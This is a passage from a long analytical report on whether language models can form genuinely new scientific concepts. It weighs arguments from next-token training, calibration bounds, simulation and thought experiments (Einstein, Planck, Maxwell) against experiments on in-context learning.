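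They also cite measurements of a Llama model with 70 billion weights, which correctly answered every question that required recalling established results about orbits, but only 17 per cent of those that required causal reasoning beyond its likely training. Its token entropy differed by only 0.011 nats between the two. This is good evidence that token entropy was a poor warning of error in that model, but weak evidence about new axioms, because the condition requires access to y*, which no physicist has. Planck could notice only that a prediction conflicted with something he already accepted. A model that checks its own work can detect such a conflict too, and if it then goes on reasoning, it uses more computation because of the error.

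### A task that next-token training fails to teach

Others have looked for the limit in the training method. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, begin by clearing away two weaker arguments. One is that a system which writes a token at a time cannot plan. By the chain rule of probability,

$$P(r_1, \ldots, r_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(r_i \mid r_1, \ldots, r_{i-1})$$

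so a good enough next-token predictor can reproduce any distribution over texts, including texts whose authors planned them carefully. The other is that errors pile up. With a 1 per cent chance of error at each token, a 200-token answer has roughly an 87 per cent chance of containing at least one. But a system that checks its work and goes back can repair errors of this kind.

Their own objection concerns teacher forcing, the usual way of training a next-token predictor. At each position the model sees the correct text so far, even if it would have written something else. To show what can go wrong, they built a simple puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central point. The prompt lists all the connections in random order and names the end of one path as the goal. The model must write the path from the centre to the goal. This is easy to solve by working backwards from the goal, because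 only one connection leads into each point.

During training, though, the model is given the correct path up to each point, so it can predict the next point by looking up which connection leads onwards, without using the goal. This shortcut works for every step except the first, where the model must choose among all the paths. Once the model has learned the shortcut, the later steps no longer provide a training signal for the search, and the model has to learn the whole backward search from a single token. If the search takes l steps with |C| candidate operations at each, Bachmann and Nagarajan show that, under their assumptions, learning takes time that grows at least as fast as |C|^l. With ten candidates and five steps, that is 100,000 combinations.

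The experiments came out as the researchers expected. The researchers trained two transformers and a Mamba model, which has a different architecture, on up to 200,000 puzzles until the models fitted them perfectly. On new puzzles of the same shape, the models chose a path at random, so with five paths they were right about a fifth of the time. A model trained to write the path backwards learned the task. Hiding the correct path during training, so that the model had to predict all the points at once, also helped on some of the easier puzzles.

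The result depends on the model having to commit to the first step before writing anything else. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that it doesn't contradict earlier proofs that models can learn such tasks when the training text spells out the intermediate steps. Current reasoning models could trace the path back from the goal in the text they write before answering. The puzzle also needs no new concept, since the whole answer is in the prompt.

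The argument may still apply to axioms. A physicist chooses axioms largely for what follows from them, but textbooks print the axioms first. A model trained on textbooks sees the equivalence principle before it has to predict the bending of light, so it gets plenty of practice at drawing consequences and very little at choosing principles. This is speculation, like Bachmann and Nagarajan's conjecture that teacher forcing yields dull stories, in which the model invents a conflict first and then forces a resolution. If correct, it would explain why models are better at deduction than at choosing axioms, and the gap would result from how people arrange their texts.

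### The Novelty Horizon

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, claim a much more general limit. They say a task lies beyond a model's Novelty Horizon if it meets any one of three conditions:

- it requires extrapolation outside the convex hull of the training data, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training examples;
- it requires causal reasoning that the correlations learned in training do not encode;
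- it requires information from after the training data end.

They tested this with a short circuit whose voltage is limited by diodes, a set-up they consider rare in training texts. A language model wrote a script to generate measurements of the circuit, once from basic specifications and once from the full experimental procedure. The researchers compared both sets of data with real measurements. In the generated data, voltage, current and resistance agreed to within about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, against about 0.006 ohms in the experiment. This suggests that the script calculated one quantity from the others instead of treating them as separate noisy measurements. Providing the full procedure did not help, as the script's voltages then all stayed below 0.3 volts, too low for the diodes' characteristic non-linear behaviour to appear.

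Because the model still failed when given extra information, Kimuya and colleagues conclude that the limit is structural. One circuit is too little evidence for that conclusion. The failure shows that the model simulated this circuit badly, which is a fair objection to relying on such simulations, but another model or a better prompt might still succeed. The task is also an odd test of discovery, because a physicist who had never measured the circuit could not supply real measurements of it either.

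The general claim assumes that models can only interpolate, and the convex hull makes this assumption look more exact than it is. A program that learns the procedure for addition from numbers below 100 can add numbers in the thousands, even though no weighted average of its examples would give those sums. Whether a model can leave the hull depends on whether it has learned a procedure or a set of averages. The condition about causal reasoning also assumes its conclusion, because it places beyond the horizon whatever the model has not learned to reason about. General relativity did not require later information, since Einstein developed it without the eclipse photographs of 1919.

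### Facts seen once

The formal result most favourable to discovery comes from work on why language models make things up. In 2024 Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala built on an old estimate from statistics. If a naturalist has caught 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species she has caught, the chance that her next butterfly will be a species new to her is about 20%. Similarly, the share of facts that occur exactly once in a training set estimates how much of the truth is missing from it. Kalai and Vempala showed that a calibrated model, one whose probabilities match real frequencies in a certain sense, must produce falsehoods at about this rate or more.

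Uzunoglu and colleagues observe that discoveries also come from the part of the truth that the training data missed. Kalai and Vempala had assumed that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and under that assumption almost no discovery is possible for any learner. Uzunoglu and colleagues replace it with a "frontier" of candidate statements, which the data make plausible without settling them. Each candidate is true with a probability between α and β. If a model is perfectly calibrated and the training set is very large, their upper bound reduces to

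$$\text{expected probability of a discovery} \le \beta \hat{\mu}$$

where μ̂ is the rate of facts seen once. With μ̂ = 0.2 and β = 0.5, at most one output in ten would be a discovery. A matching lower bound uses α and also shrinks as the model wastes its guesses on statements outside the frontier. Discoveries come with errors at a fixed exchange rate, too. If each candidate has a one in ten chance of being true, a model will put forward nine falsehoods for every discovery on the frontier.

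They tested the theory by training two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. They trained the models on the November 2024 version of a database and tested them on formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 version. They varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements occurred only once, from none to all. As this share rose, the models recovered more of the new formulas exactly, and the same happened when the task was to edit DNA sequences. The effect remained when the researchers held the number of different element combinations fixed, but disappeared when they trained a model on the same examples three or five times. With repeated training, calibration also worsened as the share rose. Training on DNA alone did not help a model discover materials.

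This is careful evidence that the make-up of the training data affects discovery, and it contradicts the view that a model can only return what it has read. But the theory assumes that every truth and every discovery comes from a finite set of statements fixed in advance. That assumption works for chemical formulas, where the elements are known and the question is which combination works, but it fits Newton's discoveries poorly because nobody in Kepler's day could have included a statement about mass. The set could be expanded to include every statement in every possible vocabulary, but then the data would have to make some statements in unheard-of terms plausible, and whether it can do so is what's in dispute. The experiments cover recombination and perhaps new rules, but not new basic concepts.

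The full upper bound includes a term for calibration error, omitted above, that raises the limit. If reinforcement learning pushes a highly trained model's probabilities away from the frequencies in its training text, the theorem no longer guarantees that the model's rate of discovery is low.

### From the loss to the ability

All these arguments depend at some point on a step from what training rewards to what the trained model can do. The loss can be split up to show how much it leaves open. If p is the true distribution of text and p_θ is the model's, the expected loss on the next token is

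$$H(p) + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big) \right]$$

The first term is the unpredictability of the text, which no model can reduce. The second measures how far the model's predictions are from the true ones, averaged over the contexts x that occur in the text. A context that never occurs has no weight in this average. Two models can therefore have the same loss and behave quite differently on a question nobody has asked before. This illustrates the non-identifiability that Reizinger and colleagues describe.

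Zahavy is right, in his case against induction, that Newtonian data would hardly have pushed a model towards general relativity during training. But a model could learn how to revise theories from texts on chemistry, law or Maxwell's equations, rather than from errors about gravity, and apply what it learned when someone points out the conflict between gravity and special relativity. Einstein, too, had learned most of his methods on other problems. A sceptic would need evidence that these methods do not transfer, and the lack of error in Newton's predictions does not show this.

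Reinforcement learning changes the objective itself, to the expected score

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[R(y)\right]$$

where R scores an answer y, so the average now runs over the model's own answers and not over human texts. Zahavy knows this method well, having worked on AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that uses it to prove theorems, and he describes a related technique in which a system invents variations of a problem and learns to solve them. His reply is that in chess and mathematics the rules stay fixed, whereas Einstein had to find new ones.

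Yet someone in 1907 could have written a partial scorer for theories of gravity. It could have checked that a theory agrees with special relativity where gravity is absent, reduces to Newton's law for weak fields and slow bodies, and accounts for the unexplained 43 arcseconds per century in the precession of Mercury's orbit. Nordström's theory would have passed the first two checks and failed the third, while general relativity passes all three. The scorer would not contain the equivalence principle, but people would have had to choose the checks, and it would also accept some contrived theories made to fit. More importantly, it can reward a good theory only after the model has proposed one.

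With search, whether next-token prediction can produce a new principle becomes a question of probability. A standard language model gives every possible sequence of tokens a probability above zero, so it always has some chance of stating a new principle. Suppose the statement takes 20 tokens. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.1, it will write the statement about once in 10²⁰ attempts, which is effectively never. At 0.5 each, it will do so about once in a million attempts, and a program that scores the attempts well could find it. To support his claim that the limit is structural, Zahavy needs to show that the probability stays too small for search to succeed however a model is trained. Neither his reading of Einstein nor the formal results show this.

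## The argument that few-shot learning and simulation can

Zahavy's case against language models also contains most of what an optimist needs. Zahavy describes Einstein's thought experiment as two processes. Einstein first imagined an observation by simulating a situation, and then inferred an explanation for it from very little evidence. An optimist can assign the first process to internal simulation and the second to few-shot learning, and put them into a loop:

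1. Imagine a variation of a familiar situation.
2. Simulate what would happen in it.
3. Notice a result that the current concepts do not explain.
4. Infer a rule from the few imagined cases.
5. Keep the rule and use it on other problems.

No step requires a new observation, so a system that could complete this loop might form concepts that are absent from its training data. But simulation and few-shot learning perform only two of the five steps, so something else must perform the other three.

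### Einstein's elevator

Einstein had a reason to try the variation he did. In 1907 he was writing a review of relativity for the physicist Johannes Stark, and he wanted to extend the theory from steady motion to accelerated motion. In the best-known version of his thought experiment, a physicist stands in a sealed elevator far from any star or planet, while something pulls the elevator along with a constant acceleration a. She lets go of a lead ball and a cork at height h. No force acts on either of them, so they keep the speed they had, and the floor catches up with them. After time t their height above the floor is

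$$h - \tfrac{1}{2} a t^2$$

The formula contains no mass, so the lead and the cork meet the floor together. If the elevator stands on the Earth instead, the height is

$$h - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{m_g}{m_i}\, g\, t^2$$

and the two land together only because the ratio of gravitational to inertial mass is the same for lead as for cork. If a equals g, the physicist cannot tell from falling objects which elevator she is in. Newton's physics predicts this agreement but leaves it as a coincidence.

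Einstein inferred that no experiment in a small enough elevator can distinguish the two situations. He then applied this rule to light. A beam takes a time d/c to cross an accelerating elevator of width d. In that time the floor gains ½ad²/c² on it, so the beam hits the far wall slightly lower. If the two elevators are equivalent, gravity must bend light too. In an elevator three metres wide on the Earth, the drop is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres, less than the width of a proton. For light that grazes the Sun, Einstein predicted a deflection of 0.83 arcseconds in 1911. The finished theory gives about 1.7 because space near the Sun is also curved, which nobody could detect inside a small elevator.

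| Step | In the elevator | What would perform it |
|---|---|---|
| Imagine a variation | Put a physicist in an accelerating box | A search over situations, guided by a problem |
| Simulate it | Drop lead and cork in both boxes | Internal simulation |
| Notice a result | Both boxes give the same result for different reasons | A comparison of explanations |
| Infer a rule | Gravity and acceleration have the same local effects | Few-shot learning, if it reaches that far |
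| Keep and reuse it | Apply the rule to light | Memory or further training |

For the last step, the system must save the rule or train on it, because few-shot learning leaves a model's weights unchanged. Otherwise, the rule is lost once the prompt is gone.

The problem is harder to notice than it seems because the simulation gave the expected result. The lead and the cork landed together, as Newton's theory predicts and Eötvös's measurements implied. A program that searched for failed predictions would have found none. Einstein noticed that physics had two unrelated explanations for one result, which is a fault in the theory rather than in its predictions.

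Inferring the rule is also harder than the name "few-shot learning" suggests, because more examples would not be enough. A simulator can drop ten thousand objects as easily as two, but every case would fit the rule that all bodies in the box fall with acceleration a. That rule is true, but it uses only old concepts and does not lead to a new framework. A learner that prefers familiar rules, as the models completing "8 + 3 =" seemed to, would probably settle on it. Zahavy likens inferring the rule to solving ARC's puzzles, but he thinks Einstein also had a "physical prior", a memory of how gravity feels, which led him to the bolder rule.

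### Old physics in, old physics out

The main objection to the loop is that a simulator trained on old physics will return old physics. A result from information theory makes this exact. Let W be the true laws of nature, D the training data and S everything the simulator produces without further observation. Then

$$I(W;S) \le I(W;D)$$

where I(X;Y) measures how much knowing Y reduces one's uncertainty about X. Simulation can lose information about nature, but it cannot add any.

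The inequality also holds for Einstein in his chair, but it limits only the information a thinker has, not what she can do with it. Someone who counts the windows of her house by imagining a walk through it learns the number without seeing anything new. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo calls this "learning by thinking" in *Learning by Thinking in Natural and Artificial Minds* (2024). She includes explaining something to oneself, mental simulation, analogy and reasoning, and holds that AI systems can learn in this way too. In her view, old contents can produce new knowledge because a mind with limited resources constructs many of its representations only when it needs them. Such knowledge is "new" in the practical sense that Rule and Piantadosi used against Fodor. Her account supports the loop, as long as the missing concept follows from what the system already has.

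Philosophers have argued over whether thought experiments do anything more than this. Galileo's most famous one is a good test case. If heavy stones fall faster than light ones, as Aristotle's followers believed, then a light stone tied to a heavy one should hold it back, and the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster.

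John Norton, in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, argues that thought experiments are reliable only when some logic governs them, most likely the ordinary logic of deduction and induction. Elsewhere he calls them "merely picturesque arguments" and says that what people learn from them comes from premises they supplied, openly or tacitly. Gendler (1998), in *Galileo and the indispensability of scientific thought experiment*, disagrees, arguing that reasoning about particular things in an imagined scene can justify a conclusion that a straightforward argument from the same information could not.

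An Aristotelian could escape Galileo's contradiction by saying that two tied stones are neither quite one body nor quite two, so the rule assigns them no speed. This reply is logically consistent, and it looks absurd only to someone who pictures the stones falling side by side and asks what difference a knot could make. Norton can call the assumption that the knot makes no difference a tacit premise, and Gendler can say that nobody would have found it without picturing the scene. Whichever of them is right about justification, someone assessing an AI system needs to know where it would get that premise. The premise may well be implicit in the training text, and if not, a decent simulator of stones and string could supply it.

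If the elevator thought experiment is an argument, as Norton holds, a language model could work through it in words, without a simulator. But the argument's last step, from falling objects to every possible experiment, is a risky induction, and simulation does not make it less risky. Norton also points out that thought experiments can be wrong, and that some pairs reach opposite conclusions. Newton, for instance, imagined two globes joined by a cord in otherwise empty space, and concluded that tension in the cord would reveal whether they were rotating. George Berkeley imagined two globes alone in space and concluded that nobody could conceive of them rotating. Two AI systems with different assumptions could disagree in the same way, and running both simulations again would not settle the disagreement.

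The objection is most serious for light. A faithful simulator of the physics of 1907 would have combined Newton's gravity with Maxwell's equations, in which gravity has no effect on light. It would therefore have shown the beam bending in the accelerating elevator and going straight in the one on the Earth, so a good enough light detector could have distinguished the two. Einstein accepted what the old physics predicted for lead and cork but rejected what it predicted for light, eight years before he finished his theory and twelve before anyone measured the bending. A system that goes round the loop must likewise be able to treat some of its simulator's results as evidence and reject others.

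Designs that keep the simulator fixed make this difficult. *Einstein World Models* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) outlines a language model that can call a video generator while reasoning, look at the clip and carry on. The paper rightly says that the model should treat the clip as a hypothesis, not as the answer. One of its examples asks whether the hands of the Bern clock tower would look frozen to someone travelling away from it at the speed of light. Under the physics of 1900 they would, but in relativity no traveller can reach that speed, so the question has no answer. A video generator will produce a clip in either case. The proposed training rewards the language model when its final answer matches a known one, and it changes how the model uses the generator but not the generator itself. This could teach the model when a clip helps, but it gives the model no practice at rejecting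 what a clip shows on a question that nobody has answered.

### How an old simulator can still yield a new concept

Kuhn thought that some thought experiments reveal a fault in a concept. Binini, Huemer and Molinari note that he first concluded that we gain concepts from them without learning about nature, and then rejected any clear line between gaining concepts and learning about nature. One of his examples, again from Galileo, concerns the word "faster". One ball drops straight down while another slides without friction down a 30-degree slope from the same height. The sliding ball takes twice as long, but both reach the bottom at the same speed, √(2gh). Someone who has a single notion of speed will say that the dropped ball is faster because it arrives first, and then that neither is faster because their final speeds are equal. To resolve the contradiction, she has to distinguish average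 speed from speed at an instant.

A simulator can produce this result without new physics. The old concept fails on an ordinary case that people had not examined closely, and the repair counts as a new basic concept by the standard set out earlier. Children come to separate weight from density in a similar way. The optimist's best targets are probably cases like this, where a field's own rules give two answers to the same question.

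James Clerk Maxwell's work on electromagnetism is a more ambitious example, and a central one for the philosopher of science Nancy Nersessian. *Abduction Without a Body?* (Farmer, 2026) summarises her view that scientists reach new concepts by building intermediate models and reworking them through analogy, imagery and thought experiment. In 1861 and 1862 Maxwell pictured a magnetic field as a mass of vortices. Neighbouring vortices had to turn the same way, so he put small balls between them, like the idle wheels in a machine, and let the motion of the balls stand for electric current. He then made the vortices elastic and calculated how fast a disturbance would cross them. The result was about 310,700 kilometres a second, close to Hippolyte Fizeau's measurement of about 314,900 for the speed of light. Maxwell concluded that light consists of waves in the same medium, and in later work he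 kept the equations but dropped the vortices.

Every part of Maxwell's machine obeyed Newton's mechanics, and no such machine exists. It still helped him reach a theory that Newton's mechanics could not accommodate, so the objection does not always hold. But Maxwell designed the machine himself, and added the balls and the elasticity when the simpler version could not do what he wanted. An AI system that can write and rewrite simulations in code is much closer to his situation than one with a fixed video generator. Maxwell's figure for the speed also depended on electrical measurements by Wilhelm Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch.

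The objection does hold where the missing piece is an observation. A simulator trained on the early measurements of hot bodies would probably have reproduced the error in Wien's formula, and Planck learned of that error from a laboratory. The objection may also hold for simulators that have not learned the old physics properly. The orbit-predicting models of Vafa and colleagues behaved as if they had learned separate rules of thumb for separate tasks. A simulator like that could fail to make the lead and the cork land together in deep space because it had never been trained on an accelerating box. The system would then be trying to explain a surprising result caused by a defect in the simulator.

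### Whether the simulator needs a body

Zahavy thinks the simulation must allow what the philosopher Lorenzo Magnani calls "manipulative abduction", which means forming a hypothesis by actively handling a model. In Zahavy's account, Einstein imagined how acceleration feels, found that it felt exactly like gravity, and concluded that they were the same thing. Language models have only descriptions of such feelings, so Zahavy wants to give AI systems world models in which they can act. Einstein's own testimony gives this view some support. In a statement that Nwadike and colleagues quote, he said that the elements of his thought were visual and some "of muscular type", and that he had to look for words afterwards.

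Feeling could not have supplied the most important premise, though, which is that the ratio of gravitational to inertial mass is the same for all materials. If the ratio were one part in a thousand higher for cork than for lead, a person in an elevator would feel no difference, but the equivalence principle would be false. Einstein was justified in ignoring this possibility because Eötvös had used an instrument to compare materials to a precision of one part in a billion, a result that a language model can read about. The muscular images may explain how Einstein came to think of the principle, but they are poor evidence that a thinker without muscles could not have done so.

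Farmer separates two claims about bodies. The first is that a reasoner must have a body that interacts with the world while it reasons, and the second is that people with bodies had to develop the language and diagrams the reasoner uses. He rejects only the first, and the second is no obstacle to language models, which train on what those people produced. In place of bodily experience he proposes "representational grounding". A new representation grounds an inference if it keeps the structure the inference depends on and makes the inference possible or much easier. A graph of a pendulum's velocity against its position contains no more data than a list of readings, but a repeating motion shows up on it as a closed curve. By this definition, the elevator thought experiment worked because it put gravity and acceleration into one picture.

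Farmer applies the idea to "identity abduction", the proposal that two apparently different structures are the same object. To count, a proposal must meet four conditions:

- nobody supplied the correspondence in the prompt;
- it states which part of one structure matches which part of the other;
- it has a consequence that others can check;
- the check comes after the proposal.

Balani and Panda suggest that the equivalence principle may be an identity abduction, and it seems to meet the conditions. It matches an acceleration in one direction with a gravitational field in the opposite direction, and it implies that gravity bends light, which can be checked.

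Farmer's evidence that a machine can do this is a single episode. In July 2026, he showed Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 a figure about gravitational-wave memory, the lasting distortion left by a passing gravitational wave. He asked it to search the web for similar-looking images and examine their sources for possible improvements. The model wrote that one panel, a sphere marked with short double-headed arrows, follows the same drawing convention as maps of weak lensing, the slight distortion of distant galaxies' shapes by matter in front of them. It then proposed that the mathematics of the memory model is equivalent to a standard method for mapping that matter.

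The check compares how each operation acts on patterns over a sphere, which physicists label by a whole number ℓ that is larger for finer patterns. Up to a constant, both multiply a pattern by

$$(\ell-1)\,\ell\,(\ell+1)(\ell+2)$$

This is 24 for ℓ = 2 and zero for ℓ = 0 and ℓ = 1, so neither method can detect the two coarsest kinds of pattern. This agreement is too specific to be only a resemblance between pictures.

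Farmer acknowledges that a person chose the search strategy, that the figure contained text, and that the checks took place in the same workflow that had produced the idea. He does not claim that the correspondence is new. Ezra Newman and Roger Penrose introduced the calculation's central operator in 1966 for work on gravitational radiation, and cosmologists later adopted it for maps of the sky. The literature already connected the two fields, so the model may have relied on that connection as much as on the drawings. By the grades used earlier, joining two known pieces of mathematics is recombination. Einstein's identification had the same form but contradicted an assumption of the field, so the form of an inference does not show how much it changes. Farmer has proposed a better test with thirty figures, including decoys that look right but do not match mathematically.

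Zheng-Xin cites Feynman's route to general relativity against Zahavy. The route also counts against the need for a body, since physicists can follow it without imagining what someone in an elevator would feel. It works largely by elimination. Gravity reaches across long distances, so the particle that carries it should have no mass. If the particle had one unit of spin, like the photon, masses would repel each other as like charges do. If it had no spin, gravity would not bend light. Two units of spin avoids both problems, and consistency then requires the particle to act on all forms of energy alike, so the equivalence principle follows. However, ruling out a particle with no spin depends on the 1919 measurement that gravity bends light.

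### Planck and the cost of error

Balani and Panda's own counterexample is Planck. To derive his radiation formula, he treated a hot body as a collection of N oscillators sharing P equal portions of energy, and counted the ways to share them out:

$$W = \frac{(N+P-1)!}{P!\,(N-1)!}$$

Three oscillators can share four portions in 15 ways. He then used Ludwig Boltzmann's relation between this number and entropy, S = k ln W. Boltzmann had also divided energy into portions to make it countable, but he let their size shrink to zero at the end. Planck could get the right formula only by keeping the portions finite, with a size hν proportional to the frequency. At temperature T, the average energy of an oscillator is then

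$$\langle E \rangle = \frac{h\nu}{e^{h\nu/kT} - 1}$$

When hν is much smaller than kT, this average energy is close to kT, the classical value. When hν is ten times kT, it is less than a two-thousandth of the classical value, so the high frequencies no longer carry unlimited energy. Planck at first regarded the portions of energy as a formal device, and he later called the step "an act of desperation". In 1905 Einstein argued that light itself behaves as if it comes in such portions.

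Planck's derivation involves no bodily sensation, so it counts against Zahavy's claim even though he limits that claim to the physical sciences. It also reaches a new concept without the simulation step. Planck borrowed a counting method and then found that he could not remove a part of it that was supposed to vanish. But he already had a formula that fitted new measurements, so his case does not prove that a jump can happen without data.

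Balani and Panda use Planck's case to support their condition that errors must carry a physical penalty for a system, but they admit that there is no direct historical measurement of the penalty Planck faced for error. They also cite Boltzmann, who suffered professionally for defending atoms. But Boltzmann was right about atoms, and he would have suffered less if he had shared his colleagues' mistake, which is the opposite of a penalty that rises with error.

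Their measurements come from Gamal Eldin (2026), in *Descriptive versus Regulatory Uncertainty in Bounded Predictive Systems*, who gave Llama models three sets of six physics problems. One set asked for familiar results, one changed a law or a constant, and one changed things so drastically that the training text was unlikely to cover them. The largest model's accuracy fell from 100 to 17 per cent, which means it went from six right answers to one. A drop that large is unlikely to be chance, but the 17 per cent figure is imprecise, because one right answer in six is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 64 per cent.

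The claim that entropy stayed flat is weaker. Gamal Eldin decided beforehand to call it flat if the averages for the three sets differed by less than 0.10 nats (units of entropy based on natural logarithms). That margin is reasonable for the smaller models, whose entropies were about 0.35. But the largest model averaged only 0.091 on the familiar problems, so its entropy could have doubled and still counted as flat. It rose by about 12 per cent on the hardest set. Gamal Eldin reports that no comparison was close to significant, with p-values of 0.568 or above. However, his averages and standard deviations give a p-value of about 0.1 for the familiar set against the hardest. With six problems in each set, that doesn't settle whether entropy stayed flat.

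He repeated the measurement on 3,000 mathematics problems with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and this result is much firmer. Accuracy fell from 95 per cent on the easiest problems to 82 and then 62 per cent on harder ones, while average entropy went from 0.172 to 0.167 and then 0.186. Average entropy is therefore a poor guide to how hard a set of problems is. But the average covers every token of an answer, and most tokens are routine. If a model gives two options equal probability at the one decisive point in a 300-token answer, that adds only 0.002 to the average. Averages over whole sets also don't show whether wrong answers had higher entropy than right ones within a set, as they would need to for entropy to be a useful warning signal.

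The problems also do not call for new axioms. One states that gravity falls off as r^2.5 and asks for the speed of a circular orbit. Setting v²/r equal to GM/r^2.5 gives

$$v = \frac{\sqrt{GM}}{r^{3/4}}$$

The problem includes the new law, so a model only has to derive its consequence. A model that gets this wrong has failed at deduction, which Zahavy thinks models are close to mastering.

Surprise is a better measure than entropy for studying how a system notices an anomaly. Entropy measures how unsure a model is before it sees a result, while surprise depends on the result itself and equals −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that result. Suppose a model is 99 per cent sure that a cork released in the accelerating elevator will float. The entropy of that prediction is 0.056 nats, but if a simulation then shows the cork hitting the floor, the surprise is 4.6 nats. A confident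 but wrong model is therefore well placed to notice an anomaly, provided that it sees the result and re-examines the assumption behind its prediction. Gamal Eldin's models received no such feedback, so his data cannot show whether they would have noticed the anomaly.

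## Testing whether a model learns a new concept from a few examples

GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, could read "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and complete "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", although nobody had told it that the task was to name nationalities. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave what is still the standard starting point for explaining this. In their account, a model learns many patterns from its training documents, such as the way biographies move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. They call these patterns concepts. The examples in a prompt are evidence about which concept applies, and the model's prediction is an average over all of them:

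$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept})$$

The last probability is the weight of each concept after the model has seen the prompt. It depends on the concept's prior (its probability before any examples) and on how well the concept predicts the examples.

Take the modified-addition prompt from the start of the report. Suppose a model gives a prior of 0.9 to "add" and 0.1 to "add, then add one". Suppose also that each answer in the prompt has a probability of 0.05 under plain addition (it might be a slip) and 0.95 under the modified rule. Each example then multiplies the odds of the modified rule by 0.95/0.05, or 19, so after n examples the odds are

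$$\frac{0.1}{0.9} \times 19^n$$

One example raises the probability of the modified rule from 10 to 68 per cent, and two raise it to about 98 per cent. Even a rule that began at one in a million would need only six such examples to reach 98 per cent. But a rule with a prior of zero stays at zero however many examples there are.

Xie and colleagues' theory assumes that the model already has the concept behind the prompt, but they also tested prompts from unfamiliar concepts. They trained small networks on artificial documents from five concepts, each a set of probabilities for moving from one hidden state to another. The networks learned to use examples from those five concepts, but a transformer failed on prompts from five others that were not in its training data. It also failed when trained on only one concept. In this experiment, few-shot learning selected among known concepts and did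 not produce new ones.

Real models are not perfect Bayesians, though. Xie and colleagues found that reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 per cent, although order should hardly matter to someone who knows that the examples are independent. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate the martingale property, which requires that a learner's average prediction after imagining another example equal its current prediction, since imagined data provides no evidence. The Bayesian account is therefore best treated as an approximation, and its zero may be approximate too.

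### What a prior of zero rules out

If a model's prior covers only a list of finished rules, any rule missing from the list has a probability of zero. A model might instead have parts and ways of combining them, and could then give some probability to every combination, including ones nobody has written down. Xie and colleagues similarly suggest that a model might handle some unseen concepts by applying general operations, such as copying or reordering, to new material.

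In the master's thesis *Complexity of In-Context Concept Learning in Language Models*, Wang (2025) tested large language models on rules that combine comparisons, fractions, "and" and "or". Each prompt uses an invented word, "bnik", to stand for a rule and gives twenty cases in which Alice or Bob does or does not have "bnik of the apples". The model then judges a new case. Wang measures a rule's complexity by the number of operators in its shortest statement. "Less than 5" has one operator, "less than half" has two and "between 5 and 10" has three. On average, accuracy fell as the number of operators rose. People also find concepts with longer logical descriptions harder to learn.

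Even this small grammar produces many rules. Comparing the number of apples Alice has with a whole number from 0 to 100, using one of four relations, gives 404 rules. Joining any two of these with "and" or "or" gives 2 × 404², or 326,432, although many are duplicates. Rules have no maximum length, but a prior can give every rule some probability if it gives longer ones small enough probabilities.

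The concepts such a learner can form still depend on the operations in its grammar. Wang's grammar has no operation for testing whether a number is prime. It can express the primes up to 100 only as a list, which takes 49 operators (25 equalities and 24 uses of "or"). That list would classify every number in the test correctly but would misclassify 101. A learner that prefers short rules would also be very unlikely to find it. If the grammar included division with a remainder, the rule for primes would be much shorter and would work for every number.

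This is Fodor's objection restated in terms of probability. Rule and Piantadosi reply that naming combinations lets a learner reach longer ideas. Their reply also applies here, but in few-shot learning the names last only as long as the prompt.

Nobody can list the parts from which a large language model builds its rules, or tell directly from them which concepts have a prior of zero. A sceptic who relies on the Bayesian account needs to find a concept that the model fails to learn even from many clear examples, while an optimist needs to find a success that no short combination of familiar terms explains.

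### How varied the training tasks must be

Researchers who train a small model themselves can set the training prior exactly. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on linear regression. Each task had a hidden vector w of eight numbers. The model saw up to 16 inputs x with their outputs y, where y was w·x plus noise, and had to predict each output from the examples before it. During training, w always came from a fixed set of M vectors.

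An ideal Bayesian who knew that set would use a weighted average of its members,

$$\hat{w} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \pi_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad \pi_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \left(y_j - w^{(i)} \cdot x_j\right)^2\right)$$

where σ² is the variance of the noise and π_i is large when the i-th vector fits the examples. This method gives every vector outside the set a probability of zero. Someone who thought that w could be any vector, with values near zero more likely, would use ridge regression, which calculates w from the examples:

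$$\hat{w} = (X^{\mathsf{T}}X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^{\mathsf{T}} y$$

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the Bayesian who knew the set, doing very well on those tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, they came closer to ridge regression. The effect of more data on the same tasks changed between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (roughly 16,000 and 33,000). With fewer tasks, the extra data made a model more specialized to them, but with more tasks it made the model better at tasks it had never seen.

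This came with slightly worse results on the training tasks than the ideal Bayesian could have achieved. The trained model did not give the new vectors a prior of zero, even though the training data did. It had learned a general method, apparently because that was easier than memorising tens of thousands of vectors. This explanation fits the findings that stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered the threshold and that more layers or wider internal representations raised it.

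The new vectors in this experiment came from the same bell curve as the training vectors, so they were not very different from them. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) describes a harder test, in which models trained on only part of the space of tasks. Once their training tasks were varied enough, these models also went from a specialised solution to one that worked across the whole space.

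These experiments are strong evidence against the claim that few-shot learning can only retrieve a task from the training data. But every new task was a linear function of inputs the model received, so the models found new rules in a given vocabulary, by the grades set out earlier. They did not have to infer that the outputs depended on an unmeasured quantity.

### Maps learned inside a prompt

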